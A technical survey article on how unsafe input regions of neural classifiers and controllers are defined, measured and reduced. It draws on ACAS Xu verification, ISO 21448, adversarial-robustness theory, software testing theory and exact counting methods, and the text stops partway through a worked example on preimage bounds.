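# Unsafe decision regions of learned models: how they are defined and measured, and whether shrinking them reduces failures

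## What an unsafe decision region is

An unsafe decision region is a set of inputs on which a learned model makes a decision that breaks a stated safety rule. The model may be a classifier, which labels an image or a sensor reading, or a controller, which chooses the next action of a machine such as a robot or an aircraft. Engineers train either kind on a finite set of examples and then run it on other inputs. The model can pass almost every test and still be wrong across a whole region of inputs, because a test set contains only some of the possible inputs. Researchers have built tools to locate and measure these regions, and engineers try to shrink them by retraining the model, repairing it or blocking its output. A model with a smaller unsafe region sometimes fails less often, but this depends on which inputs it receives in use.

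### How a network divides its inputs

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An input of five numbers is a point in five-dimensional space, and an image with a million pixel values is a point in million-dimensional space. Each unit of the network adds up weighted values from the layer before it. In the networks that researchers verify most often, the unit then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. For the input (1, 0), the hidden sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

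Each ReLU unit in a network is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network computes a linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided cell, or polytope, so the network divides its input space into a great many cells, each with its own linear formula. The verifier in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves from cell to cell and checks each one by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

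The network computes a score for each label or action and chooses the one with the best score, so the border between two decisions lies where their scores tie. Training fixes the border where there are many examples, but elsewhere it may lie almost anywhere. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that where there are no training samples, the learned function depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function that the training method favours. They add that distance from the border, which engineers often take as a sign of confidence, means little there.

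### ACAS Xu and the idea of a safety property

Much of the research on unsafe regions uses the same benchmark, a set of neural networks built for the aircraft system ACAS Xu. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) describe it in detail in *Reluplex*. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision avoidance system, and it gives horizontal turning advice when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. The original design stores its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware would have enough memory. As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

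Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. Which of the 45 networks runs depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest as in many classifiers.

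Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such testing cannot rule out faults in a continuous network, because the network may give an erroneous advisory at an input between any two tested points. A proof requires an exactly stated safety property: for every input in a given set X, the output must lie in a given safe set S.

One of their ten properties concerns a head-on encounter. The input set holds every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead and pointed almost straight back at the aircraft, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Writing f(x) for the network's output on input x, the unsafe region is everything in the input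 set that breaks the output condition:

U = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ S }

Verification papers often negate the output condition so that it describes the violation, then search for an input that satisfies both conditions. This defines the same region. Katz and colleagues proved that the region for the head-on property was empty in all 42 networks they checked.

A region is unsafe only relative to a property that somebody wrote, and people sometimes write poor properties. A verifier reports a violation in the same way whether the behaviour is harmless or a defect. Another of the ten properties covers an intruder that is very far off and much slower than the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. Of the 36 networks it covers, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory,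 so a turn already under way can continue even when the intruder is far off. A property on advice at large vertical separation also failed, on the single network it covers. There, the counterexample (a single input that violates the property) confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulation, and the plan was to retrain the network.

### Classifiers and controllers

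For a classifier, the unsafe region is the set of inputs that receive a dangerous wrong label. Many wrong labels are not dangerous, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, but mistaking a child for a shadow on the road is. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its severity passes some threshold, and they note that it may do so in some parts of the input space and not in others.

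An exact safety property is usually harder to state for image classifiers than for ACAS Xu, because nobody can write a formula for, say, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The usual substitute is to require the same label throughout a small box around one input whose label is known. Katz and colleagues tried this on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. Around one of them, they found a change of advisory within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. People who know the application must again judge whether such a change matters. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that a verifier searched larger groups of ACAS Xu inputs that should share an advisory and found exceptions in six groups. Experts on the system judged those exceptions to be small-range or borderline cases of no great interest.

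For a controller, the property is a rule about the action in each state. If the rule for a wheeled robot is "never drive forward with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead", the unsafe region is the set of states in which the controller breaks the rule by driving forward. Engineers also call a state unsafe if the machine later crashes from it, but the unsafe region includes such a state only if the controller's action there breaks the rule. A robot that is already too fast to stop may brake as hard as it can and hit the wall without breaking the rule. A robot may also break the rule by choosing "forward" for a twentieth of a second, then correct itself at the next reading and touch nothing.

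Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of controllers by trial and error on a grid game and on robot navigation without a map. They report the unsafe region, as a percentage of the input domain, separately from the collision rate. Katz and colleagues make a similar distinction. They prove properties of the advisories and leave it to later work to show that an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

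### Four measures of the same region

The crudest measure is whether the region contains any inputs. Most verifiers return either one counterexample or a proof that none exists. A proof establishes that the model satisfies the property, but a counterexample doesn't show how large the region is. Marzari and colleagues criticize this because two models that both break the property look equally bad, even if one breaks it on a tiny fraction of inputs and the other on nearly all of them. Whether any unsafe input exists still matters by itself when an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker needs only one.

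Marzari and colleagues therefore work with the violation rate, the share of the property's input set that lies in the unsafe region:

V = volume of U / volume of X

On a grid of points, counting replaces volume. In their toy network, let both inputs range from 0 to 1 and require that the output never be negative. In steps of 0.01 there are 10,201 input points, 8,951 of them give a negative output, and the violation rate is 87.7%. (Counting violations in networks of realistic size is a hard problem in its own right.)

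A violation rate is meaningful only for a stated input set, and these sets vary greatly in size. The head-on property covers a tiny part of the ACAS Xu input space. Another of the ten properties covers nearly all of it, allowing any angle, any heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Multiplying the ranges shows that the head-on set fills about one part in 40 million of that larger box. A network could give the wrong advice in every head-on encounter of this kind and add only about 0.0000025 percentage points to its violation rate over the whole box.

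Marzari and colleagues also suggest reading the violation rate as a probability, namely the chance of an unsafe decision. That is correct if the inputs arrive uniformly, every part of the input set as likely as any other of equal volume. Aircraft do not fly that way and cars do not drive that way. What one needs instead is the operating distribution, which describes how often each input occurs in use. If p(x) is its density, the probability that the next input falls in the unsafe region is

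F = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x in U

When every unsafe decision counts as a failure, F is the failure rate per decision, and multiplying it by the number of decisions per hour gives an hourly rate. When some unsafe decisions cause no failure, or the machine can fail after decisions that broke no rule, finding the failure rate of the whole system takes further analysis. The violation rate is the same integral with a uniform density over X in place of p. It equals F when the unsafe region's share of the inputs met in use equals its share of the volume of X, as it does when p is uniform.

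Failures also differ in what they cost. If c(x) is the harm that an unsafe decision does on input x, the expected harm per decision is

H = ∫ c(x) p(x) dx, taken over all x in U

This is a special case of Varshney and Alemzadeh's general definition of risk, the integral of loss times the joint density of inputs and true labels. People who care about F or H probably report V so often because computing it requires only the network and the property. F and H require p, which engineers have to estimate from records of use. Varshney and Alemzadeh reserve the word "risk" for cases where the distribution is known, and use "epistemic uncertainty" where it is not. They also warn that any real system receives a finite number of inputs, so its actual losses can be much larger than its expected losses.

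### Two regions compared

Suppose a hypothetical model has two separate unsafe regions, A and B, and its property covers the whole input space. Region A fills 2% of the volume, in a part of the space where inputs rarely fall during use. Region B is tiny, but it lies in a part where inputs often fall.

| Unsafe region | Share of volume | Share of operating inputs | Unsafe decisions per million inputs |
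|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.001% | 10 |
| B | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| A and B together | 2.01% | 0.501% | 5,010 |

Removing only A cuts the unsafe volume by 99.5%, but the failure rate falls by just 0.2%, from 5,010 per million to 5,000. Removing only B would eliminate 99.8% of the failures while leaving 99.5% of the unsafe volume in place.

The engineer may not know this. Of ten thousand test inputs drawn uniformly from the space, about 200 would land in A and about one in B, so A would look like the model's main weakness and B like a stray error. Ten thousand inputs from service logs would include about 50 from B and most likely none from A. Regions as small as B do occur in trained controllers. Corsi and colleagues found violations concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss. They also found that a few such inputs could still have a major effect on the system's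 safety.

Accounting for harm can reverse the order again. B produces 500 times as many unsafe decisions as A, but A is the better target if one unsafe decision in A does more than 500 times the harm of one in B. A mid-air collision could easily be more than 500 times as harmful as a needless turn.

### The scenario areas of ISO 21448

Car makers face the same distinctions in a less mathematical form. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise even though no component has broken. A typical concern is a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a lorry, and the introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such problems are relevant. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that, under German rules for automated vehicles,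 compliance with the standard suffices for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the relevant inputs are those of ordinary traffic and foreseeable misuse, not deliberate attacks.

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
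| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), which uses the 2019 version, hazard identification is meant to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and mitigation is meant to move them from area 2 to area 1.

Summaries of the standard tend to describe its aim in terms of size. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the main objective as increasing the proportion of scenarios that end safely and decreasing the proportion that do not. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) states that fewer hazardous scenarios lead to lower risk. Removing a hazardous scenario cannot add risk if everything else stays fixed, but the gain may be as small as the 0.2% from region A. Retraining does not keep everything else fixed. Corsi and colleagues saw unsafe regions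 move around the input space during training in patterns they could not predict.

Summaries of the standard leave out some of its qualifications. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) reports that the clause on the four areas includes a warning that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on severity and probability of occurrence. For areas 2 and 3, developers must therefore reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains, so work can stop while area 3 still contains scenarios. As examples of an acceptance criterion, the draft that preceded the standard (ISO, 2021) gave two failure rates,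 a maximum number of incidents per hour and one accident per given number of kilometres.

The boundary of a scenario area is vaguer than that of an ACAS Xu property, though. Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", which separates areas 2 and 3 from the rest, and that the obvious definition using the surrounding terms is circular. They propose starting from harm and defining the other terms from it. They also distinguish the probability of meeting the condition that triggers the bad behaviour, such as a sheet of ice on the roof of the truck ahead, from the probability of being in a situation where the behaviour can hurt someone. A single p(x) can hide this distinction. The two events are not independent in general, and Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to account for the dependence.

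A failure rate can also fall without any change to the model. ISO lists functional restrictions alongside system modification among its remedies. If a car's automated mode cannot be turned on in snow, for example, the same network receives fewer of the inputs on which it fails. Measuring the benefit requires knowing how often those inputs occur. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only ordinary customers' vehicles can provide representative figures, and they describe how best to represent the resulting distributions as an open research question.

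## Theory: why size, nearness and failure rate can differ

The volume of an unsafe region does not determine the failure rate or the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest unsafe one. That distance is how far an attacker has to change the input. A theorem about random noise connects size with distance, but the size can shrink enormously while the distance to the nearest error barely changes. The link between separate unsafe regions and the failure rate comes from the theory of software testing, much of which dates from the 1980s and 1990s.

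### How near an error must be

A classifier can label an image correctly but mislabel some copies of it that have Gaussian noise added. The noise is an independent random amount, with standard deviation s, added to each of the n numbers that make up the image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of all mislabeled inputs the error set, and assumes that the noise never changes the right label. The error set is the unsafe region for a property that forbids every wrong label. The probability m that a noisy copy falls in the error set is a kind of volume, in which each part of the input space is weighted by how often noisy copies land there.

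In the simplest case the classifier is linear and all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary at distance D from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and along any one direction the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation s. It therefore crosses the boundary with probability m = Φ(−D/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

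D = −s Φ⁻¹(m)

For m = 1%, the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ gives −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33s away.

The whole noise vector is far longer than that. Each of the n numbers adds s² on average to its squared length, so the length is close to s√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the length is about 388s. A random change of that length causes an error one time in a hundred, while a change just over 2.33s long in the right direction causes one every time. Ford and colleagues make the same comparison for CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 3,072 numbers each. With s = 0.1, typical noise has length 5.54 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

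A neural network's error set may not have a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for sets of any shape. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states that, for s = 1, if a set has probability Φ(a), then the set of all points within distance r of it has probability at least Φ(a + r). Sets with a flat boundary grow the slowest. For general s, the bound is Φ(a + r/s). An error set of probability m has a = Φ⁻¹(m), so the bound reaches one half when r = −sΦ⁻¹(m). At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within this distance of an error, which is the same expression as in the flat case. At least a share 1 − m of them lie within twice that distance, so with a 1% error rate, at least 99% of the noisy copies lie within 4.65s of an error.

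| Error probability in noise (m) | Half the noisy copies have an error within | As a share of the noise length, 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33s | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 0.80% |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 1.22% |
| One in a billion | 6.00s | 1.55% |

Shrinking the error set from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold reduction, only about doubles the bound on the distance to the nearest error. How much this reduces failures depends on where the inputs come from. If the system receives images with this kind of noise, its failures also fall 10,000-fold. But an attacker who can choose the change needs one at most about twice as large as the old bound.

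The theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance, so a small error set can lie much closer than the bound. For example, suppose the wrong labels formed thin parallel sheets spaced 0.2s apart, each a millionth as thick as the spacing. The sheets would have a total probability of about one in a million, yet every input would be within 0.1s of one. Measuring only the size of an error set therefore can't guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest error.

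### What Ford and colleagues measured

The theorem applies to noisy copies, so a model could still be correct everywhere near each clean image and make its errors further out. Ford and colleagues therefore tested real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies got a wrong label. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most favours a wrong label. On models for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, most of the distances to these errors were close to the values given by the formula for a flat boundary.

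In one ImageNet case, adding noise with s = 0.08 to a panda photograph made the model label 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. The typical length of the noise was 31.4. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The rate at which noise produces one wrong label can therefore poorly predict the distance to another.

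Ford and colleagues compared five models with the isoperimetric bound and found that they were already close to it. Such a model can move errors much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors. They found this pattern in adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distance from noisy images to errors mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

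A model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, did the opposite. Adversarial training made it more resistant to small changes, and earlier work had found that it in effect converts grey pixels to black or white, which cancels such changes. But its accuracy in Gaussian noise with s = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Its nearest errors were farther away than the ordinary model's, but its error set, as weighted by the noise, was larger, so engineers would pick a different model depending on whether they judged by nearness or size.

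A failed search for nearby errors is weak evidence that there are none. Several published defences against attack had only made errors harder for the usual search to find, and Ford and colleagues found that those defences did not make models more robust to Gaussian noise. They recommend testing on random corruptions, partly because this is much easier than finding the true nearest error.

Their title attributes nearby errors to test error in noise, but this cannot be the only cause. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) highlights a result in which the geometry of the problem alone produces nearby errors, even for classifiers with no error on ordinary test inputs. The two positions are compatible, since a classifier may be perfect on clean images and still err on noisy ones. An engineer could therefore remove every error that occurs under the operating distribution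 and still leave some within an attacker's reach.

### Failure regions in ordinary software

Conventional programs also have unsafe regions, which software engineers call failure regions. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) examined some in programs that process radar tracks. The programs came from an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from a single specification. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, which Knight (1987) submitted to NASA, contains an earlier version of the study with pictures of the regions. To draw each picture, the researchers fixed all but two of the inputs, ran the program over a grid of values for those two, and marked the points where the output was wrong.

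The regions contained no correct points at the resolution of the grid. They varied greatly in size. The grid spacing was 0.2 for one region, on coordinates that run from −40 to 40, and 0.000001 for another, so a grid square in the first picture has 40 billion times the area of a square in the second.

Ammann and Knight wanted to know whether a program could move its input out of such a region at run time. Radar readings are imprecise, so moving every point slightly gives the program an equally legitimate input. If a check rejects the first output, the program can try again on the altered data. According to Knight, a single retry with a shift of 0.001 eliminated the failures from the fault with the tiny region. For the fault with the large region, even three retries with a shift of 0.1 left 75% of the failures. These figures assume a check that catches every wrong output, which is hard to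 build. With such a check, retrying lowers the failure rate without changing the failure region, and how much it helps depends on how far an input has to move to leave the region.

### Delivered reliability

Developers usually learn about failure regions from tests, and which regions they find depends on the tests they choose. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, with operational testing, in which they draw inputs at random from the operating distribution. The paper measures how often the program would fail in use after developers had fixed everything the tests revealed, whereas earlier comparisons measured which approach was more likely to find a failure.

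Suppose the program has a single failure region. An input in use falls in it with probability q, and a debug test falls in it with probability d. All T debug tests miss the region with probability (1 − d)^T. If they miss, the failure probability stays at q, and if any test hits, the developers remove the region and it drops to zero. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore

- q(1 − d)^T for debug testing
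- q(1 − q)^T for operational testing, where each test hits the region as often as an input in use does

Debug testing is better than operational testing exactly when d is greater than q. With q = 0.001, d = 0.01 and 500 tests, the expected failure probability is about 0.0000066 after debug testing and 0.0006 after operational testing. If debug tests cost more, the same budget buys fewer of them. For small probabilities, debug testing is then better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests it allows.

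With several separate regions, the expected failure probability is the sum of these terms:

E = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

The number of failures found can be misleading, because debug tests that concentrate on regions with a tiny qᵢ can find many failures while hardly changing the sum. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In the earlier example of regions A and B, a thousand tests drawn uniformly from the input space would leave an expected 4,524 failures per million inputs, while a thousand operational tests would leave 43.

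They also give an example with six regions. One causes a failure on 1% of inputs in use and each of the other five on 0.1%, for a total of 1.5%. The target is 1%, which the developers can reach by removing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug testers run one test in each of six parts of the input space, each containing one region. Their test for the large region has a 1% chance of hitting it.

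| Six tests | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug, certain to hit four small regions, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

In the last two rows, the testers are very good at guessing where the program fails and are almost sure to find a failure. They are still less likely to reach the target than someone who draws six inputs at random from ordinary use.

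The formula also gives some guidance on where to test. Suppose the testers can shift their attention between regions but the sum of all the dᵢ is fixed. With a single test, they should put all their attention on the region with the largest qᵢ. With more tests, it helps to spread attention to rarer regions, because further tests of a common region mostly find what an earlier test would have found. A region should never be easier to find than another that causes more failures in use.

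The case for debug testing is strong when failures are already very rare. If a region causes one failure in ten million inputs, a million operational tests have less than a 10% chance of hitting it. Frankl and colleagues concede that only a deliberate search offers any hope of further improvement in such cases. But such a search cannot show how reliable the program has become. Operational tests can estimate the failure rate directly, although extremely low rates would require an impossibly large number of tests.

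The better method may also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, with one common failure region and 19 rare ones, debug testing is slightly better after 400 tests, and the two methods are equal at about 1,318. After 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves a failure probability of 0.0007, compared with 0.0019 for debug testing.

All these results are averages. Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extend the comparison to programs of varying quality. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results from Strigini and Pizza indicating that a debug tester who does better on average would also get more variable results, and so more often deliver a program with an unacceptably high failure rate.

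### Adams's study of IBM software

The failure rates in these examples are invented. In 1984, Adams studied how uneven the rates are in IBM software that customers run. He wanted to know whether users should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them trouble. He modelled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own rate per unit of running time, and estimated how many problems removing each defect would prevent.

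Most of the benefit of fixing defects came from a relatively small number that often caused failures, and these turned up early in a product's life. Once a product had accumulated hundreds of months of use, typical users did better to install a fix for most newly found defects only if the defect caused them a problem. Installing a fix costs money and can introduce a new defect, and removing a defect that a user will almost certainly never meet has hardly any value for that user.

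The important defects turn up early because they cause failures most often. A defect that causes failures at rate λ remains undetected after running time t with probability e^(−λt). If developers remove each defect at its first failure, its expected contribution to the failure rate at time t is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. Defects with much higher rates have probably been removed by then, and those with much lower rates add little to the failure rate. So N defects together contribute at most N/(et) on average, whatever their individual rates or the volume of their failure regions. For 100 defects, the bound is one failure per 272 hours after 10,000 hours of running, and one per 27,000 hours after a million.

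A defect can matter more to a manufacturer than to a single user. If it causes one failure per thousand years of running on one machine, it will cause about a hundred a year across 100,000 machines. If each failure could kill someone, the defect is well worth removing even though it hardly affects any one machine's reliability. Frankl and colleagues count failures without weighing their consequences, and suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity.

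### What changes when the program is a learned model

The failure probability in this theory is the integral F from the previous section, written as a sum over separate inputs. This definition and the warning about counting failures found both apply unchanged to neural networks.

The analogy between learned models and programs fails for repair. Frankl and colleagues define a fix as a change that removes certain failures and adds none, and they acknowledge that real changes to programs don't always meet this definition. Such a fix shrinks the failure region and can never make the program less reliable. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it adjusts weights that affect decisions throughout the input space. If it removes errors on inputs that have total probability q in operation and creates errors on inputs that have total probability r, the failure rate changes by r − q. The failure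 rate therefore rises whenever r exceeds q, even if the new unsafe region has a smaller volume than the old one.

Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on other kinds of corruption. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 91.8% on shot noise, the speckle that cameras produce in poor light. It fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on images with reduced contrast, and from 77% to 38% in the heaviest fog. Averaged over all the corruptions in the test, accuracy improved from 76.3% to 81.2%. But if half the images had shot noise and half had low contrast, the error rate would be 24.3% before the retraining and 24.7% after it.

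Retraining may also fail to remove the region it targets. In the software model, developers use one failing test to find the cause and remove the whole region. But a network can learn the right answers for its new training examples without learning them for similar inputs. After training on noise with s = 0.15, another of the CIFAR-10 models was 99.9% accurate on noisy versions of its training images and 77.5% accurate on noisy versions of new images.

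The theory also assumes that testers notice every failure, but for photographs, somebody usually has to supply the right label before a failure can be recognized. It treats a program's inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a controller's actions affect its later inputs, so retraining it can change p(x) as well as the unsafe region.

If a fix can only remove failures, the program will still pass every test it passed before. Retraining can also introduce new failures, so an engineer has to rerun the earlier tests afterwards, including those far from the region the retraining was meant to repair.

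## Computing the region exactly or within proven bounds

For small networks, software can prove that an unsafe region is empty, compute its exact size, or bound it between an inner and an outer shape. These methods take far more computation than testing, and the amount rises very quickly with the number of inputs.

### Verification as a yes-or-no question

A yes-or-no verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if some input in the property's input set produces an unsafe output, and UNSAT if none does.

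Many verifiers push the whole input set through the network layer by layer and compute an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network could produce. The enclosure usually also contains outputs that the network never produces, because the verifier replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight-line bounds. If the enclosure contains no unsafe output, the property holds. If it does contain unsafe outputs, the network may never produce them, so the verifier looks for an input that leads to one. When it finds none, it splits the problem in two, which tightens the bounds, and repeats the process on each part. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) notes that this method, called branch and bound, creates exponentially many subproblems in the worst case, and the verifier has to settle all of them.

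Koller and colleagues' own tool creates fewer subproblems because it discards safe inputs as it goes. It describes the input set and the output enclosure with the same variables, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the input. In their worked example, the inputs form a square with two variables, b₁ and b₂, each ranging from −1 to 1. The first output is 1 + (b₁ − b₂)/2, and it is unsafe at 1.5 or more. An input can therefore be unsafe only if b₁ − b₂ is at least 1, which limits unsafe inputs to one corner, an eighth of the square. The tool discards the rest and continues with that corner. They report that it performs competitively with the top tools from an international verification competition.

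### Counting the unsafe inputs

A yes-or-no verifier can also measure the size of a region if it runs many times on smaller and smaller boxes. Marzari and colleagues call the counting task #DNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network and # is the usual mark of a counting problem. Their exact algorithm starts with the whole input set as one box and asks up to two questions about it:

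1. Does the box contain an input that breaks the property? If not, the whole box is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Does the box contain an input that satisfies the property? If not, the whole box is unsafe and adds its full size.

The second question is the first with the output condition reversed, so the same verifier works for both. If both answers are yes, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. It ends with a set of boxes that are each wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe boxes divided by the size of the original box.

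For example, a model might have a single input with the values 1 to 8 and break the property on 6, 7 and 8. The full range is mixed, so the algorithm splits it. The half from 1 to 4 is safe, and the half from 5 to 8 is mixed. The algorithm splits the mixed half into 5 and 6, which are mixed, and 7 and 8, which are both unsafe. A last split shows that 5 is safe and 6 is unsafe. The unsafe boxes hold 2 + 1 = 3 values out of 8, a violation rate of 37.5%.

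This algorithm produced the figure of 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7%, for the two-input network in the first section. Running that network on all 10,201 points would give the same figure. This becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because a grid with steps of 0.001 and five inputs between 0 and 1 has about 10¹⁵ points.

The algorithm can settle a huge safe or unsafe box with one or two questions, so its work depends mainly on the border between safe and unsafe inputs. In the example with eight values, the border is a single point, and doubling the number of values adds at most one more split. With two inputs, the border is a curve, and wherever it runs at a slant, the algorithm must keep splitting until the boxes are as small as the grid allows. If there are N grid steps along each of d inputs, a border that crosses the whole space touches roughly N^(d−1) of the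 smallest boxes. With steps of 0.001, this is about a thousand boxes for two inputs and a trillion for five, which would take about 32 years at a thousand boxes a second.

### Why exact counting is hard

A cleverer way of splitting might avoid some of this work, but no method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that even the yes-or-no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

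The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. In the network, each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and

- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- a clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is
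- the output is the sum of the clauses, which equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

If the property forbids that output, every counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT puzzle. Marzari and colleagues point out that each solution also matches exactly one counterexample, so the number of counterexamples equals the number of solutions. Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the solutions of 3-SAT is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for counting counterexamples exactly in any network would therefore solve all of these counting problems quickly too.

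This result concerns the worst case, and an ordinary network could be easier to analyze than one built to encode a puzzle. Marzari and colleagues therefore timed their counting algorithm on randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and on ACAS Xu networks.

| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network 1 | 2 | 20.78% | 234 minutes |
| Random network 2 | 2 | 55.22% | 196 minutes |
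| Random network 3 | 2 | 68.05% | 210 minutes |
| Three random networks | 5 | No result | Stopped at 24 hours |
| One random network | 10 | No result | Stopped at 24 hours |
| 34 ACAS Xu networks | 5 | No result | Stopped at 24 hours |

Checking whether a network had any violation at all was much faster. On the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow intruder, a leading verifier took about 8 seconds to find a violation in each of three networks, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none. For larger networks, the same researchers offer CountingProVe, a randomised method that gives bounds that hold with a stated probability instead of an exact result.

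### Inner and outer polytopes

Another way to save work is to accept a small gap between what is proven safe and what is proven unsafe. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The unsafe region is the preimage of the unsafe outputs, restricted to the property's input set. Computing this region exactly means going through the network's linear cells, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of units. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead builds one set of polytopes that lies inside the preimage and another that contains it.

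The method first bounds each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's sum h can be anything from −2 to 2, ReLU(h) is never above the line (h + 2)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range, and never below the line ah, for any slope a between 0 and 1. The method then works back from the output through the layers, combining these lines into two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the network's true score and one that is never below it.

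Their running example is a network that takes a vehicle's position (x₁, x₂) in a square with sides of length 2 and assigns it to one of four parking lots. The network prefers lot 1 to lot 3 if the difference between their scores is positive. Over the whole square, this difference is

- at least 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63
- at most −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18

At (0.5, 0.5) the lower formula gives 0.295, so the network certainly scores lot 1 higher than lot 3. At (0.5, 1.5) the upper formula gives −0.325, so it certainly scores lot 3 higher. At (0.5, 0.9) the lower formula gives −0.105 and the upper gives 0.275, so either lot could score higher. The inner polytope for lot 1 contains the points where the lower formulas against all three rival lots are positive or zero. The outer polytope is defined the same way, using the upper formulas.

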